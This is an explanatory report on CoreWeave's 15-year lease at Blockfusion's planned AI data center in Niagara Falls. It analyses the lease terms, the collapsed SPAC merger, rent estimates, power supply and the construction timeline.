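# CoreWeave's lease at Blockfusion's Niagara Falls data center

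## What was announced, and by whom

On 16 September 2026 Blockfusion USA, Inc., which runs a cryptocurrency-mining data center in Niagara Falls, New York, announced that its subsidiary North East Data, LLC had signed a 15-year anchor lease with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. An anchor lease is the lease of a site's first and largest tenant, on which the developer's lenders and investors rely. *Blockfusion USA Subsidiary Signs 15-year Lease With CoreWeave* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the news the same day. As of early December 2026, the computing halls that CoreWeave would use do not exist, and on 1 December Blockfusion ended the merger that was meant to bring in its first construction money.

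### The companies

CoreWeave is an AI cloud company, or "neocloud" in the trade press, that fills data centers with AI chips and sells computing time on them. It started out as a cryptocurrency miner. Its customers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *CoreWeave стала клиентом оператора криптомайнинговых ЦОД Blockfusion в Ниагара-Фолс* (2026), a Russian-language article on the lease. CoreWeave builds some of its own data centers but mostly relies on ones run by other companies.

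CoreWeave is growing very fast and losing money. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and net interest expense of $846 million contributed to a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, was about $132.5 billion.

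Blockfusion is much smaller than CoreWeave. It was founded in 2019, and its Niagara Falls site is a former coal-burning power plant at 5380 Frontier Avenue. The company bought the plant the year it was founded and turned it into a mining center, according to *Blockfusion Niagara Falls*, an entry in Data Center Map's industry directory. It mined bitcoin there and also housed other miners' machines for a fee, a service known as colocation. A transformer exploded and caught fire at the site in May 2022. After the repairs, a change in a city ordinance halted operations, and Blockfusion has since won permission to resume.

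Data Center Map and the business site Connect Money both put the existing facility's capacity at about 46 megawatts, while The Energy Mag's *Blockfusion Touts Up to $5.4B From AI Lease as SPAC Deal Advances* (2026) gives 50. In a June 2026 joint release with its merger partner, Blockfusion (2026) described itself as "transitioning to become an operator" of high-performance computing and AI infrastructure, so by its own account it was not yet in the business that a lease with CoreWeave requires.

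North East Data, the subsidiary through which Blockfusion holds the campus, signed the lease, rather than Blockfusion itself or its merger partner. The merger agreement terminated in December was between other parties. The public summary of the termination lists side agreements that lapsed with the merger, on matters such as shareholder support, share lock-ups and non-competition, but does not list the CoreWeave lease.

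The merger partner was Blue Acquisition Corp., a Nasdaq-listed special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC has no business of its own. It raises cash by selling shares on a stock exchange, then looks for a private firm to merge with. The merger gives that firm a stock-market listing and, if all goes well, the cash. The terms valued Blockfusion's equity at about $450 million before any new money came in, according to *Blockfusion Enters into Business Combination with Blue Acquisition Corp* (2025), a notice from Winston & Strawn, the law firm that represented Blockfusion.

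The lease is much more important to Blockfusion than to CoreWeave. Blockfusion estimated in June that the guaranteed part of the lease could bring in about $2.8 billion over 15 years, an average of about $187 million a year. That annual amount is about half of one percent of the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave plans in capital expenditure. The $2.8 billion total is more than six times the value that the merger agreement put on all of Blockfusion.

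### Mining, AI and the megawatt

Cryptocurrency mining means running the computers that keep a digital currency's records. Bitcoin mining machines around the world compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, which they can do only by guessing, trillions of times a second. The first machine to succeed adds the next batch of transactions to the shared ledger, and its owner receives newly issued coins. Since all miners' machines do much the same thing, miners with cheaper electricity tend to make more profit.

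An AI data center trains AI models or runs them for users, which is quite different work from mining cryptocurrency. But both kinds of facility use a very large, steady supply of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Both need land, a substation and a grid connection that can carry the load. A miner that has secured these owns something an AI company wants, even if the AI company has no use for the mining machines. Philbert Shih, an analyst at Structure Research, makes this point about AI cloud companies in general, saying that they go where they can find land and energy, and that cryptocurrency firms have both.

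Data center capacity is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so a facility that draws 50 MW for an hour uses 50 megawatt-hours of energy. Data center contracts usually count critical IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers. It excludes cooling and electrical losses, so the whole site draws more than the stated figure.

Parlato (2026) puts the entire city of Niagara Falls' power use at about 50 MW in *The $1.5 Billion Project*, an opinion piece supporting a different data center in the city. If that figure is right, Blockfusion's existing mine can draw about as much power as all the city's homes and businesses. The June letter of intent mentioned 85 MW of guaranteed capacity for the AI customer and up to 300 MW in total, or six times the city's use. The region has power to offer. Parlato gives a figure of about 2,600 MW for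 the nearby Robert Moses hydroelectric plant.

The Energy Mag reported that Blockfusion puts its cost of electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, all charges included. A 50 MW facility running at full capacity all year would use 438 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $26 million at that rate. Every additional cent per kilowatt-hour would add more than $4 million a year.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks large AI data centers, estimates that 268 MW of IT power at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, also in western New York, corresponds to the computing power of about 526,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a yardstick. That is roughly 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Including a further building, which Epoch AI thinks likely contains Google's own AI chips, raises the campus-wide figure to about 2,400. At those ratios, 85 MW in Niagara Falls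 would hold the equivalent of 170,000 to 200,000 H100s. This range is only a rough guide, since CoreWeave's choice of chips for the site could move the number a good deal in either direction.

### From merger agreement to termination notice

The lease announcement came ten months into an attempt to take Blockfusion public. Blockfusion (2025) announced the merger agreement with Blue on 19 November 2025, the day it was signed. At the time, the companies expected to complete the merger in the first half of 2026, and Blockfusion was talking about expanding the campus to more than 100 MW, as Connect Money reported. The dates of the later amendments and the termination come from secwatch.observer's *Blockfusion terminates SPAC merger with Blue Acquisition Corp* (2026), an automated summary of a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

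| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Blockfusion and Blue sign the merger agreement |
| 8 December 2025 | Blockfusion files the merger's registration statement with the SEC; revised versions follow on 9 February and 1 May 2026 |
| 19 March and 6 May 2026 | The parties amend the merger agreement for the first and second time |
| 30 June 2026 | Blockfusion and Blue announce a letter of intent with an unnamed AI customer; third amendment |
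| 14 July 2026 | New York suspends state environmental permits for large new data centers for up to one year |
| 31 July and 2 September 2026 | Fourth and fifth amendments |
| 16 September 2026 | Blockfusion announces the signed lease and names CoreWeave |
| 21 September 2026 | Sixth amendment |
| 30 November 2026 | The merger's outside date, after which either side may walk away |
| 1 December 2026 | Blockfusion sends Blue written notice of termination |
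| 2 December 2026 | An SEC filing makes the termination public |

A letter of intent sets out proposed terms before a contract and is mostly not binding. The June letter bound the parties only on confidentiality, exclusivity and governing law. It nonetheless came with a much larger plan for the campus, which was now on a "development pathway" to more than 300 MW, up from the more than 100 MW planned in November 2025.

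The merger was running late. The companies had first hoped to close it in the half-year that ended on the day the letter of intent was announced. Alex Martini, then Blockfusion's chief executive, said in the June release that the company was focused on getting through the SEC's review of the registration statement and closing as efficiently as possible. Three more amendments to the statement followed, the last of them five days after the lease announcement. The notice of termination went out just under eleven weeks after the lease announcement, signed by Emiliano Lo Manto as chief executive of Blockfusion USA and Robert Scott as chief financial officer.

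### Who has confirmed the lease

The public accounts of the lease cite two companies, but both are on the landlord's side, which makes them closer to one source. dpa-AFX attributes the announcement to Blockfusion. ServerNews relays a report in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, which credits the information to Blue, the SPAC that means to buy Blockfusion. The attributions don't conflict, since the two companies had also issued the June news jointly, and a listed SPAC has to keep its investors informed about its acquisition target.

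On 16 September, the day of the announcement, Holloway (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Signs 15-Year Niagara Falls Lease With Blockfusion* that CoreWeave had not yet confirmed the deal. That report does not cover the months since. The company's next major opportunity to confirm the lease was its third-quarter results. Wheatley (2026) covered these in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* on 10 November, when the company also raised its forecast for the year. The headline figures neither confirm the lease nor count against it. CoreWeave has a backlog of $132.5 billion and could easily include a commitment of this size in a total for all its leases without naming Niagara Falls, so even a results release that omitted the site would be weak evidence about the lease.

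It seems very likely that a signed lease exists, although CoreWeave has not commented on it. Blockfusion and Blue had a strong reason to want the lease announced, because the June release made a signed anchor lease one of the conditions for $175 million in convertible notes, which are debt that the holder may exchange for shares. That money was to help pay for the first construction. But inventing a contract with a named, listed company during an SEC review would be extremely risky, and CoreWeave would have every reason to object publicly. The details of the lease are less certain because they come from only one side.

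CoreWeave is probably the "leading AI customer" in the June letter. ServerNews treats the two as the same, and the lease terms it reports (15 years, with two possible five-year extensions) match those in the letter. The letter's exclusivity clause would also have made it awkward for Blockfusion to sign a different customer eleven weeks later. The identification still needs some care because the best-known figures attached to the CoreWeave lease, including the 85 MW and the $2.8 billion, date from June, when the customer had not been publicly named and the terms were only proposals.

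## What the lease commits CoreWeave to

CoreWeave has most likely promised to rent 85 MW or somewhat less in Niagara Falls for 15 years, starting when Blockfusion hands over working data halls. There is no sign that it has promised to rent 300 MW. Both megawatt figures come from the June letter of intent, not from the lease CoreWeave signed in September.

### From the letter to the lease

According to Blockfusion (2026), the customer in the June letter "would commit to up to 300 MW of total critical IT capacity", including 85 MW of guaranteed capacity that Blockfusion would deliver in tranches, or stages. Each phase would have a firm 15-year term, with two five-year renewals at the customer's option. The Energy Mag reported that the proposal also depended on due diligence and financing. The companies still had to negotiate a definitive lease for each tranche, including what Blockfusion would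 design and build, so the customer would have owed no rent if it had withdrawn in July.

The main change in September was that CoreWeave signed a lease, a contract that a court can enforce. The lease may still have conditions. Leases for buildings that don't exist yet often let the tenant leave if the landlord hasn't raised the money, obtained the permits or started construction by a set date. So CoreWeave can't leave whenever it likes, but we can't tell from the signing alone what would allow it to leave.

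The fullest account of the signed terms is the one in ServerNews, and it is short:

| Term | June letter of intent | Signed lease, as ServerNews reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial term | 15 years for each phase | 15 years |
| Renewals | Two, of five years each | Two, of five years each |
| Guaranteed capacity | 85 MW, in tranches | No figure |
| Total capacity | Up to 300 MW | No figure |
| Start of rent | No date | No date |
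| Late or failed delivery | No terms | No terms |

So far, the length of the lease and the renewals are the only terms that clearly carried over. Neither the lease nor a securities filing that sets out its terms has turned up, so it is unclear whether the companies have disclosed the other terms.

The signed capacity could be smaller than 85 MW. If each tranche needs its own lease, as Blockfusion said in June, the one lease that dpa-AFX reported in September might cover only the first tranche. But the June release also said the company had to sign "the anchor offtake lease agreement" before it could sell its convertible notes. (An offtaker is a customer that commits to taking a project's output, in this case data center capacity.) The singular "agreement" suggests one main contract for the whole guaranteed amount, perhaps with a schedule for each tranche. This second reading seems somewhat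 more likely, but the evidence is thin. Blockfusion's June revenue estimate was also based on "up to 85 MW" of guaranteed capacity, which makes 85 MW the maximum. At the average rent worked out below, every 10 MW less would reduce the 15-year total by about $330 million.

### What take-or-pay guarantees

Take-or-pay means that a customer pays for the capacity it has contracted whether or not it uses it. If Blockfusion delivered 85 MW and CoreWeave found customers for only 40 MW of computing, CoreWeave would still owe rent on all 85 MW. Without such a clause, a landlord whose tenant was short of business would lose income just when it would be hardest to find another tenant. Lenders therefore care much more about the guaranteed megawatts than about any others.

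"Guaranteed" here means that CoreWeave has committed to pay, but nobody has guaranteed that the capacity will exist. A take-or-pay clause normally applies to capacity that the landlord has made available, so it protects Blockfusion against weak demand for computing but not against its own failure to build. Because the halls are still unbuilt, CoreWeave probably owes little or no rent.

The start date for rent is unknown. In leases of this kind, rent usually starts when the landlord hands over a hall that has passed its tests, or on a fixed date soon afterwards. With delivery in tranches, rent would probably start separately for each tranche. Blockfusion gave no delivery date in June. By contrast, when Hut 8, a listed energy and data center company, announced an AI lease on 1 December 2026, it set a target of finishing construction in the second quarter of 2027, according to secwatch.observer's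 *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026).

The penalties for lateness are also unknown, and they may matter more than anything else in the contract. A typical lease would give the tenant free rent or cash credits for each day of delay, and the right to cancel if the delay passes a final deadline. If the tenant stopped paying, the landlord could typically claim the unpaid rent and look for a replacement. CoreWeave has good reason to want a strong right to cancel, because it supplies its own chips, and chips bought for a late building earn nothing. Blockfusion's future lenders would want a tenant that finds it very hard to leave. Blockfusion said in June that the lease would have "contractual mechanisms designed to support financing and project-level debt capacity", which suggests that it was trying to give lenders some of what they want. It did not say what the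 mechanisms were, and the signed lease may balance these interests differently.

dpa-AFX names the tenant as CoreWeave, Inc., the listed parent company. If the parent did sign, the landlord has a claim on the whole of CoreWeave and not just on a subsidiary with few assets, but a one-line wire report is weak evidence of which legal entity signed. The landlord is North East Data, LLC, a subsidiary of Blockfusion, which is a small company. Unless Blockfusion has guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations, any compensation CoreWeave won for late delivery would have to come from North East Data's own assets. The right to cancel the lease is therefore probably worth more to CoreWeave than the right to sue.

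### The other 215 megawatts

If 85 MW of the 300 MW was guaranteed, the other 215 MW, more than 70% of the headline figure, was not. Blockfusion said the customer would "commit to up to" 300 MW. That phrase sets a maximum on what CoreWeave might rent but no minimum, so a customer that took only 85 MW would have kept the commitment.

An AI lease can include rights to further capacity. For example, CoreWeave leased 250 MW in North Dakota from the data center developer Applied Digital, with an option on 150 MW more, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota*. Under an option, the landlord has to keep the capacity available for as long as the option lasts, but the tenant can let it lapse.

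A right of first offer is weaker. It requires the landlord to offer new capacity to the existing tenant before approaching anyone else, but the two sides generally still have to agree on a price, and the tenant can decline. Fluidstack, another AI cloud company, leased 245 MW from Hut 8 in December 2025 and received a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more, according to *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack. That right also depends on Hut 8 getting more power to the site, so 1,000 MW is the most that might ever be offered.

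It's unclear whether CoreWeave's lease contains an option on the remaining space, a right of first offer, or neither. An option could stop Blockfusion from renting that space to someone else, while a right of first offer would only slow it down. CoreWeave would not owe rent in either case on capacity it had not chosen to take.

Blockfusion also lacked the land for the larger campus when it announced the letter. It had an exclusivity agreement with the owner of parcels big enough for the full plan and was negotiating to buy them. Among other risks, it warned that it might not be allocated the additional power or get the necessary permits.

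Blockfusion estimated revenue only for the guaranteed 85 MW, not for the other 215 MW. At the same average rent, 300 MW would bring in almost $10 billion over 15 years. Blockfusion was looking for investors, so it would presumably have wanted to publish that figure if it thought it could defend it.

### What the revenue estimate implies about rent

Blockfusion estimated in June that 85 MW could bring in about $2.8 billion over the first 15 years, or about $5.4 billion over 25 years if the customer used both renewals. It published no rent, but these totals are enough to work out roughly what rent it assumed. Everything that follows is inferred from that estimate, not taken from the signed lease.

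An average of about $187 million a year on 85 MW is $2.2 million per megawatt a year, or $183 per kilowatt a month, which is the unit in which data center landlords usually quote rent. (This is about 18% more per megawatt than Applied Digital expected from CoreWeave in North Dakota.)

Blockfusion's 25-year total of $5.4 billion is based on a higher average rent in the ten renewal years. Those years account for $2.6 billion, or $260 million a year, which is 39% above the $187 million average for the first 15 years. At a flat $187 million a year, the 25-year total would be about $4.7 billion.

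Suppose that the rent rises by the same percentage every year, including during the renewals. Call the first year's rent R and the yearly rise g. Then

- R × ((1 + g)^15 − 1) / g = $2.8 billion
- R × ((1 + g)^25 − 1) / g = $5.4 billion

Dividing the second line by the first removes R:

((1 + g)^25 − 1) / ((1 + g)^15 − 1) = 5.4 / 2.8 ≈ 1.93

A rise of about 2.7% a year solves this. Putting 2.7% back into the first line gives a first-year rent of about $154 million. The rent would then develop as follows, if CoreWeave took all 85 MW at once:

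| Lease year | Rent for the year | Per kilowatt a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $154 million | $151 |
| 8 | $185 million | $182 |
| 15 | $224 million | $219 |
| 16 (first renewal) | $230 million | $225 |
| 25 (end of second renewal) | $293 million | $287 |

These estimates are imprecise because Blockfusion rounded both totals. The $2.8 billion and $5.4 billion figures could each be off by up to $50 million. The first year's rent could therefore be between $146 million and $162 million, and the yearly rise could be between 2.2% and 3.2%, which includes round numbers such as 2.5% and 3%.

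The Hut 8 lease can be used to check the method because its yearly rise in base rent is public. Hut 8 (2026) valued the lease at $7.2 billion over 18 years. secwatch.observer lists the yearly rise as 3.0% and the potential value with two ten-year renewals as about $21.3 billion. If the 3.0% rise continues through the renewals, applying the same formula to the $7.2 billion gives $21.27 billion, so at least one landlord in this market calculates its totals this way.

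Blockfusion may instead have set a flat rent of $187 million a year for 15 years, followed by a 39% jump when the lease renews, which would produce the same totals. This would change the first-year figure much more than the average. With a flat rent, Blockfusion would collect $33 million more in the first year than the table shows, when a newly built site is most likely to be short of cash.

Delivery in tranches would also change the timing. If half of the capacity opened a year after the other half, the first calendar year would bring in only about half of the $154 million, and the last payments of the initial term would arrive in the sixteenth year. The total would still be $2.8 billion if each tranche ran for its full 15 years.

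### Why contracted revenue is not yet income

Blockfusion's estimate assumed that the customer would sign on the terms in the letter, that both sides would fully perform the lease, and that neither would end it early. The September signing met part of the first condition, but whether the lease has the same capacity and rent as the letter is unknown. The other two conditions can't be settled for many years. The company also described its forecasts for the AI business as unaudited and speculative. This is standard legal language, but it is accurate here because the business has not started.

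The $5.4 billion figure is less certain than the $2.8 billion because nearly half of it depends on whether CoreWeave chooses to renew, a decision it won't have to make for about 15 years. If data center space is cheaper by then, CoreWeave can leave or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower rent. If space is scarce, it will probably stay. The renewal options therefore mostly benefit CoreWeave, though they also let the landlord show investors a larger figure.

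Even the $2.8 billion is revenue, before the landlord's costs. How much would be left depends partly on who pays for electricity, which Blockfusion did not say in June. Running 85 MW of computers around the clock takes about 745 million kilowatt-hours a year. At Blockfusion's stated power cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $45 million, not counting cooling. If the rent had to cover this, electricity would use up 29% of the first year's $154 million.

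In large AI leases, it is probably more usual for the tenant to pay the property's running costs. Hut 8's new contract is a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Hut 8 expects the lease to produce average net operating income of $400 million a year. Net operating income is the rent minus the costs of running the property, before interest, depreciation and income tax. The rent is $7.2 billion over 18 years, which also averages $400 million a year, so Hut 8 expects practically all of it to become net operating income. If the Niagara Falls lease works the same way, its $187 million a year would be close to net operating income. Blockfusion would then have to repay whatever it borrowed to build the halls from that money, and construction at this scale is expensive enough that the repayments could absorb much of the rent.

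The $2.8 billion estimate also adds up dollars from different years as if they were worth the same. An investor who wants a 10% yearly return, to take an illustrative rate, would value the 15 years of rising rent at about $1.4 billion on the day rent begins. That is half the estimate, before subtracting construction costs. Each year of delay would reduce the value today by about 9%, or roughly $120 million for the first year. The $2.8 billion total would stay the same, because it would still cover 15 years of rent.

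## Turning a crypto-mining site into an AI data center

Blockfusion can reuse the land, the grid connection and the fiber-optic lines at its Niagara Falls mine, but it will have to build almost everything between the grid connection and CoreWeave's chips. It will also need more electricity, because the mine's supply of about 50 MW is too small for the 85 MW of computing in the June letter of intent. No approval for a larger supply has been found.

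### From power plant to bitcoin mine

The site was originally a power plant, which probably explains its grid connection, since the heavy lines that carry electricity out of a plant can also bring it in. According to Global Energy Monitor's *North East Data LLC Niagara facility*, an entry in a database of cryptocurrency mines, the owners modified the coal-fired plant in 2007 to burn biomass and material made from old tires, then mothballed it in 2013. It had been idle for about six years when Blockfusion bought it.

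In December 2021, Niagara Falls stopped new bitcoin mining for 180 days while it worked on zoning rules, according to CoinDesk's *First a Hum and Then a Bang* (2022). Noise complaints at that stage mostly concerned another company's mine, about three miles from Blockfusion's.

The explosion at Blockfusion's site on 10 May 2022 cut power to 3,225 machines belonging to Bit Digital, a listed mining company that rented space there, but did no serious damage to the machines or the building. Bit Digital blamed "faulty equipment owned by the power utility". That may well be right, but Bit Digital was planning to claim lost revenue, and the mayor told CoinDesk that nobody had asked the fire department to investigate. A neighbor who saw the explosion from about 400 yards away said such blasts had been more common when the site was still a power plant.

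When the moratorium ended, the city ordered Blockfusion to shut down over zoning, according to CoinDesk's *Blockfusion* page. Bit Digital disclosed the order in October 2022. Blockfusion's executives argued that their mine stood in an industrial area and was not the source of the loudest complaints, The Energy Mag reported. But in July 2023 the city council split over noise at Blockfusion's site, and the company's permit application stalled. The company tried again in February 2025 with a draft environmental impact statement, according to The Energy Mag's *BlockFusion Renews Bid for Niagara Falls Bitcoin Mining Permit After Long Delay* (2025). Later that year, it won approvals to reopen.

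It's unclear whether the mine closed in between. The Energy Mag described it as dormant for nearly 20 months, but in December 2023 Blockfusion signed a contract to host mining machines for a customer called NY 3 Mining, with 15 MW allocated from the first day (*Co-Location Mining Services Agreement*, 2023). In March 2025 the two companies amended it to give the customer a rebate in any month when mining paid poorly, which suggests that machines were running. Part of the site may have kept mining during the dispute, though the contract is only evidence of what the two companies planned.

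### What carries over

The grid connection is the main thing Blockfusion has to offer. On an investor call the day they announced their merger, Blockfusion and Blue Acquisition Corp (2025) said that a data center on undeveloped land takes five to seven years, most of it spent waiting for power. Both companies had an interest in making the wait sound long, but a site with 50 MW already running does have a real head start over undeveloped land.

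An AI data center can also use the site's existing fiber. Blockfusion's executives said a signal takes just under a millisecond to reach Toronto and less than four to reach New York or Boston. These are presumably one-way times, since light in fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond and Boston is about 650 km away. Someone using a chatbot wouldn't notice delays this short. They matter even less for training a model, where most of the traffic stays inside the building.

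Land is a tighter constraint. The existing site covers about 5 acres, and the adjacent parcels would bring it to roughly 40, The Energy Mag reported. Fitting 85 MW of computing on 5 acres would mean 17 MW per acre, more than twice the density of 300 MW on 40 acres. Blockfusion might therefore want some of its neighbor's land even for the guaranteed phase. But it was already planning 106 MW before it announced the larger campus, so it seems to have thought the first phase would fit on the existing site.

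Little of the mining equipment is useful to CoreWeave, and some of it doesn't belong to Blockfusion. For a planned expansion, NY 3 Mining was to supply two transformers and 15 containers to house its machines, and it may take them away when the contract ends. The contract runs for 38 months from the first delivery of machines. If the machines arrived on schedule, just after the signing, the term ends around February 2027 and then renews for short periods unless one side gives notice, so the mining contract is unlikely to delay the conversion by much.

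### Why a miner can live with power cuts

Each guess a mining machine makes is independent of the last, so the machine can resume guessing after a power failure. The owner loses an hour's income for an hour's outage, which rarely justifies buying batteries and generators. Blockfusion told NY 3 Mining in the contract that it "does not provide backup power" and that the facility was subject to swings in local temperature, wind and humidity.

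Blockfusion takes part in demand response, in which large electricity users earn or save money by using less when the grid is short of power. The local grid operator can shut off the mine in an emergency, and Blockfusion is not liable to its customer for the interruption. NY 3 Mining can also stop its machines whenever electricity costs more than the coins are worth, and can automate that decision.

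A power cut does much more harm to an AI company than to a crypto miner. Training a large model spreads one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If some chips lose power, the others usually have to stop, and the operator must restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If the chips are running a finished model for users, they lose service.

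A miner's main running cost is electricity, which it stops using when the machines stop. CoreWeave would have to pay for its chips and rent whether or not the chips were running, and the chips would cost far more than the rent. At the average rent in Blockfusion's June estimate, renting 85 MW for an hour would cost about $21,000, more than three times the cost of the electricity the whole site would use in that hour at Blockfusion's stated price.

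### From Tier 1 to Tier 3

Blockfusion describes the present mine as a Tier 1 data center and plans to rebuild it to a Tier 3 design. The tiers come from the Uptime Institute, an organization that certifies data centers, and run from 1 to 4:

| Tier | Backup | What can shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batteries and a generator, but no spare components and only one path for power and cooling | Maintenance or a single fault |
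| 3 | Spare components and more than one path, so that staff can service any part while the computers run | Some unexpected faults |
| 4 | Separate systems that keep running if any one of them fails | A single fault should not |

The industry often quotes about 29 hours of downtime a year for Tier 1 and 1.6 hours for Tier 3. These are rules of thumb, and a well-run Tier 1 site can beat them.

Blockfusion uses the tier labels loosely. Kant Trivedi, its chief operating officer, told investors that Tier 3 would provide "fault tolerance", which is strictly a feature of Tier 4. Tier 1 includes a generator and batteries, so a mine without backup power doesn't meet even that standard. The company therefore has more upgrading to do than "Tier 1 to Tier 3" suggests.

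Blockfusion would have to install a second power path, with its own transformers, switches and cables, so that either path could carry the load while the other was off. It is unclear whether the two paths would start at different substations. If both depended on the same utility equipment, an accident like the one in 2022 could cut off both and leave the site on its generators. Money is probably not the main obstacle to a second substation. National Grid, which runs the local network, built a new 115-kilovolt station elsewhere in the city for $19.2 million, according to its *Power Supply*. Nothing indicates that this station will serve Blockfusion.

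**Backup power.** Batteries carry the load for the first seconds or minutes of an outage, while generators start. A large diesel generator typically produces 2 to 3 MW, so a 106 MW site would need about 35 to 53 of them, not counting spares. An installation of that size needs air permits.

Blockfusion's design allows for up to 200 kilowatts in each rack, the cabinet that holds the computers. In the NY 3 Mining contract, 4,860 machines share 15 MW, or about 3.1 kilowatts each, so a rack at full power would draw as much as about 65 of those machines. At that maximum, 425 racks would use 85 MW.

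**Liquid cooling.** Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Mines usually remove it by blowing air through the machines with fans, which make the sites noisy. Air can't practically remove 200 kilowatts from a single cabinet. In a typical liquid-cooled hall, pipes carry coolant to metal plates on the chips, and pumps move the heat to coolers outside. Blockfusion would need to build this plumbing from scratch. The outdoor coolers may also have large fans, so liquid cooling won't necessarily end the noise dispute.

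The executives said they had finalized the designs and checked the budget and schedule with outside firms, including the architects Gensler and the engineers JB&B and Thornton Tomasetti. These are established firms, which makes the design more credible, but building it depends mostly on money and electricity.

### Four megawatt figures

Blockfusion's announcements contain four main figures for the size of the campus, and they don't all measure the same thing:

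| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | Power for the existing mine | In use |
| 85 MW | Critical IT capacity guaranteed in the June letter | Not built |
| 106 MW | Stated full potential of the present site | Needs about 56 MW of extra power |
| 300 MW | Critical IT capacity of the larger campus | Needs more land and much more power |

The company gave two slightly different figures for the running capacity on the same day. It reported 46 MW in its merger press release, which the trading platform Webull carried, while its chief executive said 50 MW on the investor call.

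The 85 and 106 MW figures probably describe the same project. Their ratio is about 1.25, which would mean that each megawatt of computing needs another quarter of a megawatt for cooling and electrical losses. This is an inference, since Blockfusion gave the figures seven months apart and didn't connect them, but the ratio is reasonable for a liquid-cooled data center.

The Niagara Falls site has a smaller margin between total power and computing power than another former mining site CoreWeave leases. Structure Research's *CoreWeave leases triple-digit MW data centre capacity from Galaxy Digital* (2025) reports that a 200 MW substation supports CoreWeave's 133 MW of critical IT capacity in western Texas, a ratio of 1.5. At that ratio, 106 MW in Niagara Falls would support only about 71 MW of computing. But a substation can have spare capacity, so the Texas site doesn't necessarily use 1.5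 MW for each megawatt of computing. Niagara Falls also has cooler weather, so cooling should take less power there.

If the ratio of total power to computing power is 1.25, the existing 50 MW could support about 40 MW of computing. The first 25 MW that Blockfusion planned to deliver would need about 31 MW, so the company could probably open its first AI hall without new power if it stopped most of the mining. The full 85 MW would need more power than the site now has, and 300 MW of computing would need about 375 MW, seven and a half times the present supply.

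Blockfusion warned in June that it might not be allocated more power, which suggests that it did not yet have that power. When Trivedi told investors in November 2025 that "We already have the power", he was right about the first 50 MW at most.

### How cheap and how clean the power is

At the stated 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 106 MW all year would cost about $56 million:

106,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.06 = $55.7 million

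Blockfusion said its electricity price was roughly half the national average. That is about right compared with the 2024 average for all US customers, including homes and shops, which was around 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial customers paid about 8 cents, so Blockfusion's discount relative to them was closer to a quarter.

An AI data center may not pay the same price for power. Under the 2023 contract, Blockfusion charged NY 3 Mining the same variable rate it paid its supplier at the time, EnergyMark, so the price moved with the market. No later supply contract has turned up, so it is unclear who sells Blockfusion its power now or whether any of the price is fixed.

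A miner can also get a lower average price than an AI company from the same supplier, because it can switch off when power is expensive. Suppose electricity costs 5 cents in 95% of hours and 30 cents in the rest. A miner that stops during the expensive hours pays 5 cents, while a data center that runs all year pays an average of 6.25 cents, or 25% more. The AI company would probably also lose some of the demand-response income, unless it could switch to its own generators. If Blockfusion's 6 cents reflects the way a mine uses power, it underestimates what CoreWeave would pay.

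The state-owned New York Power Authority runs the big hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls and sells power to businesses under individual contracts, so being nearby doesn't by itself give a company cheap hydropower. The authority's *Notice of Public Hearing* includes a contract with a cold-storage company, for example, but none with Blockfusion has turned up. A mine with a large allocation of state hydropower would also have had less reason to buy at a variable rate from EnergyMark, so the 6 cents is more likely a market price in a part of the state where power is cheap.

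The "100% clean energy" claim that Blockfusion's chief executive made in the November call has a similar weakness. Because electricity from different plants mixes on the grid, companies usually support such claims with renewable energy certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. Blockfusion kept the rights to any renewable credits from NY 3 Mining's operations, though it agreed to help the customer certify that its coins came from clean energy. At 106 MW, the site would need about 929,000 certificates a year, and CoreWeave could make the claim only if Blockfusion passed them on or CoreWeave bought its own.

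Blockfusion could probably buy that many, which would make the claim true on paper. But opening a data center nearby won't increase the hydroelectric plant's output, so other plants would have to supply at least some of the extra electricity. In the June press release, Blockfusion used the more cautious term "low-carbon".

### When the first halls could open

Blockfusion's executives gave two timelines in the November 2025 call, both counted from the day the funding arrives. Alex Martini, then the chief executive, said redeveloping the site would take 16 to 18 months. Later in the call, Trivedi said the company could start delivering capacity in about 18 to 20 months. The extra two months might be for testing, but neither Blockfusion nor Blue Acquisition Corp explained the difference.

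Neither executive specified how much money had to arrive. If the clock starts with the first payment, Blockfusion would still need the rest in time to keep the builders working. Taking the estimates at face value, the first delivery would come at these times:

| Money arrives | After 16 months | After 18 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | November 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 |
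| 1 January 2027 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | November 2028 | January 2029 | March 2029 |

By the summer of 2026, Blockfusion expected to deliver the first 25 MW during 2027 and to have all 85 MW running and billed throughout 2029, according to The Energy Mag. That schedule was already tight, because even at the fastest estimate of 16 months, the money had to arrive by the end of August 2026 for any capacity to open in 2027. The merger was still pending in late September, ServerNews reported. Blockfusion ended it on 1 December, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the SEC filing.

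By its own estimates, Blockfusion can no longer meet its 2027 target unless it had other funds and started building early. If funding arrived at the start of 2027, the first hall would be ready in mid to late 2028. The remaining 60 MW was due up to two years after the first 25 MW, so the first full year with all 85 MW would probably be 2030 at the earliest.

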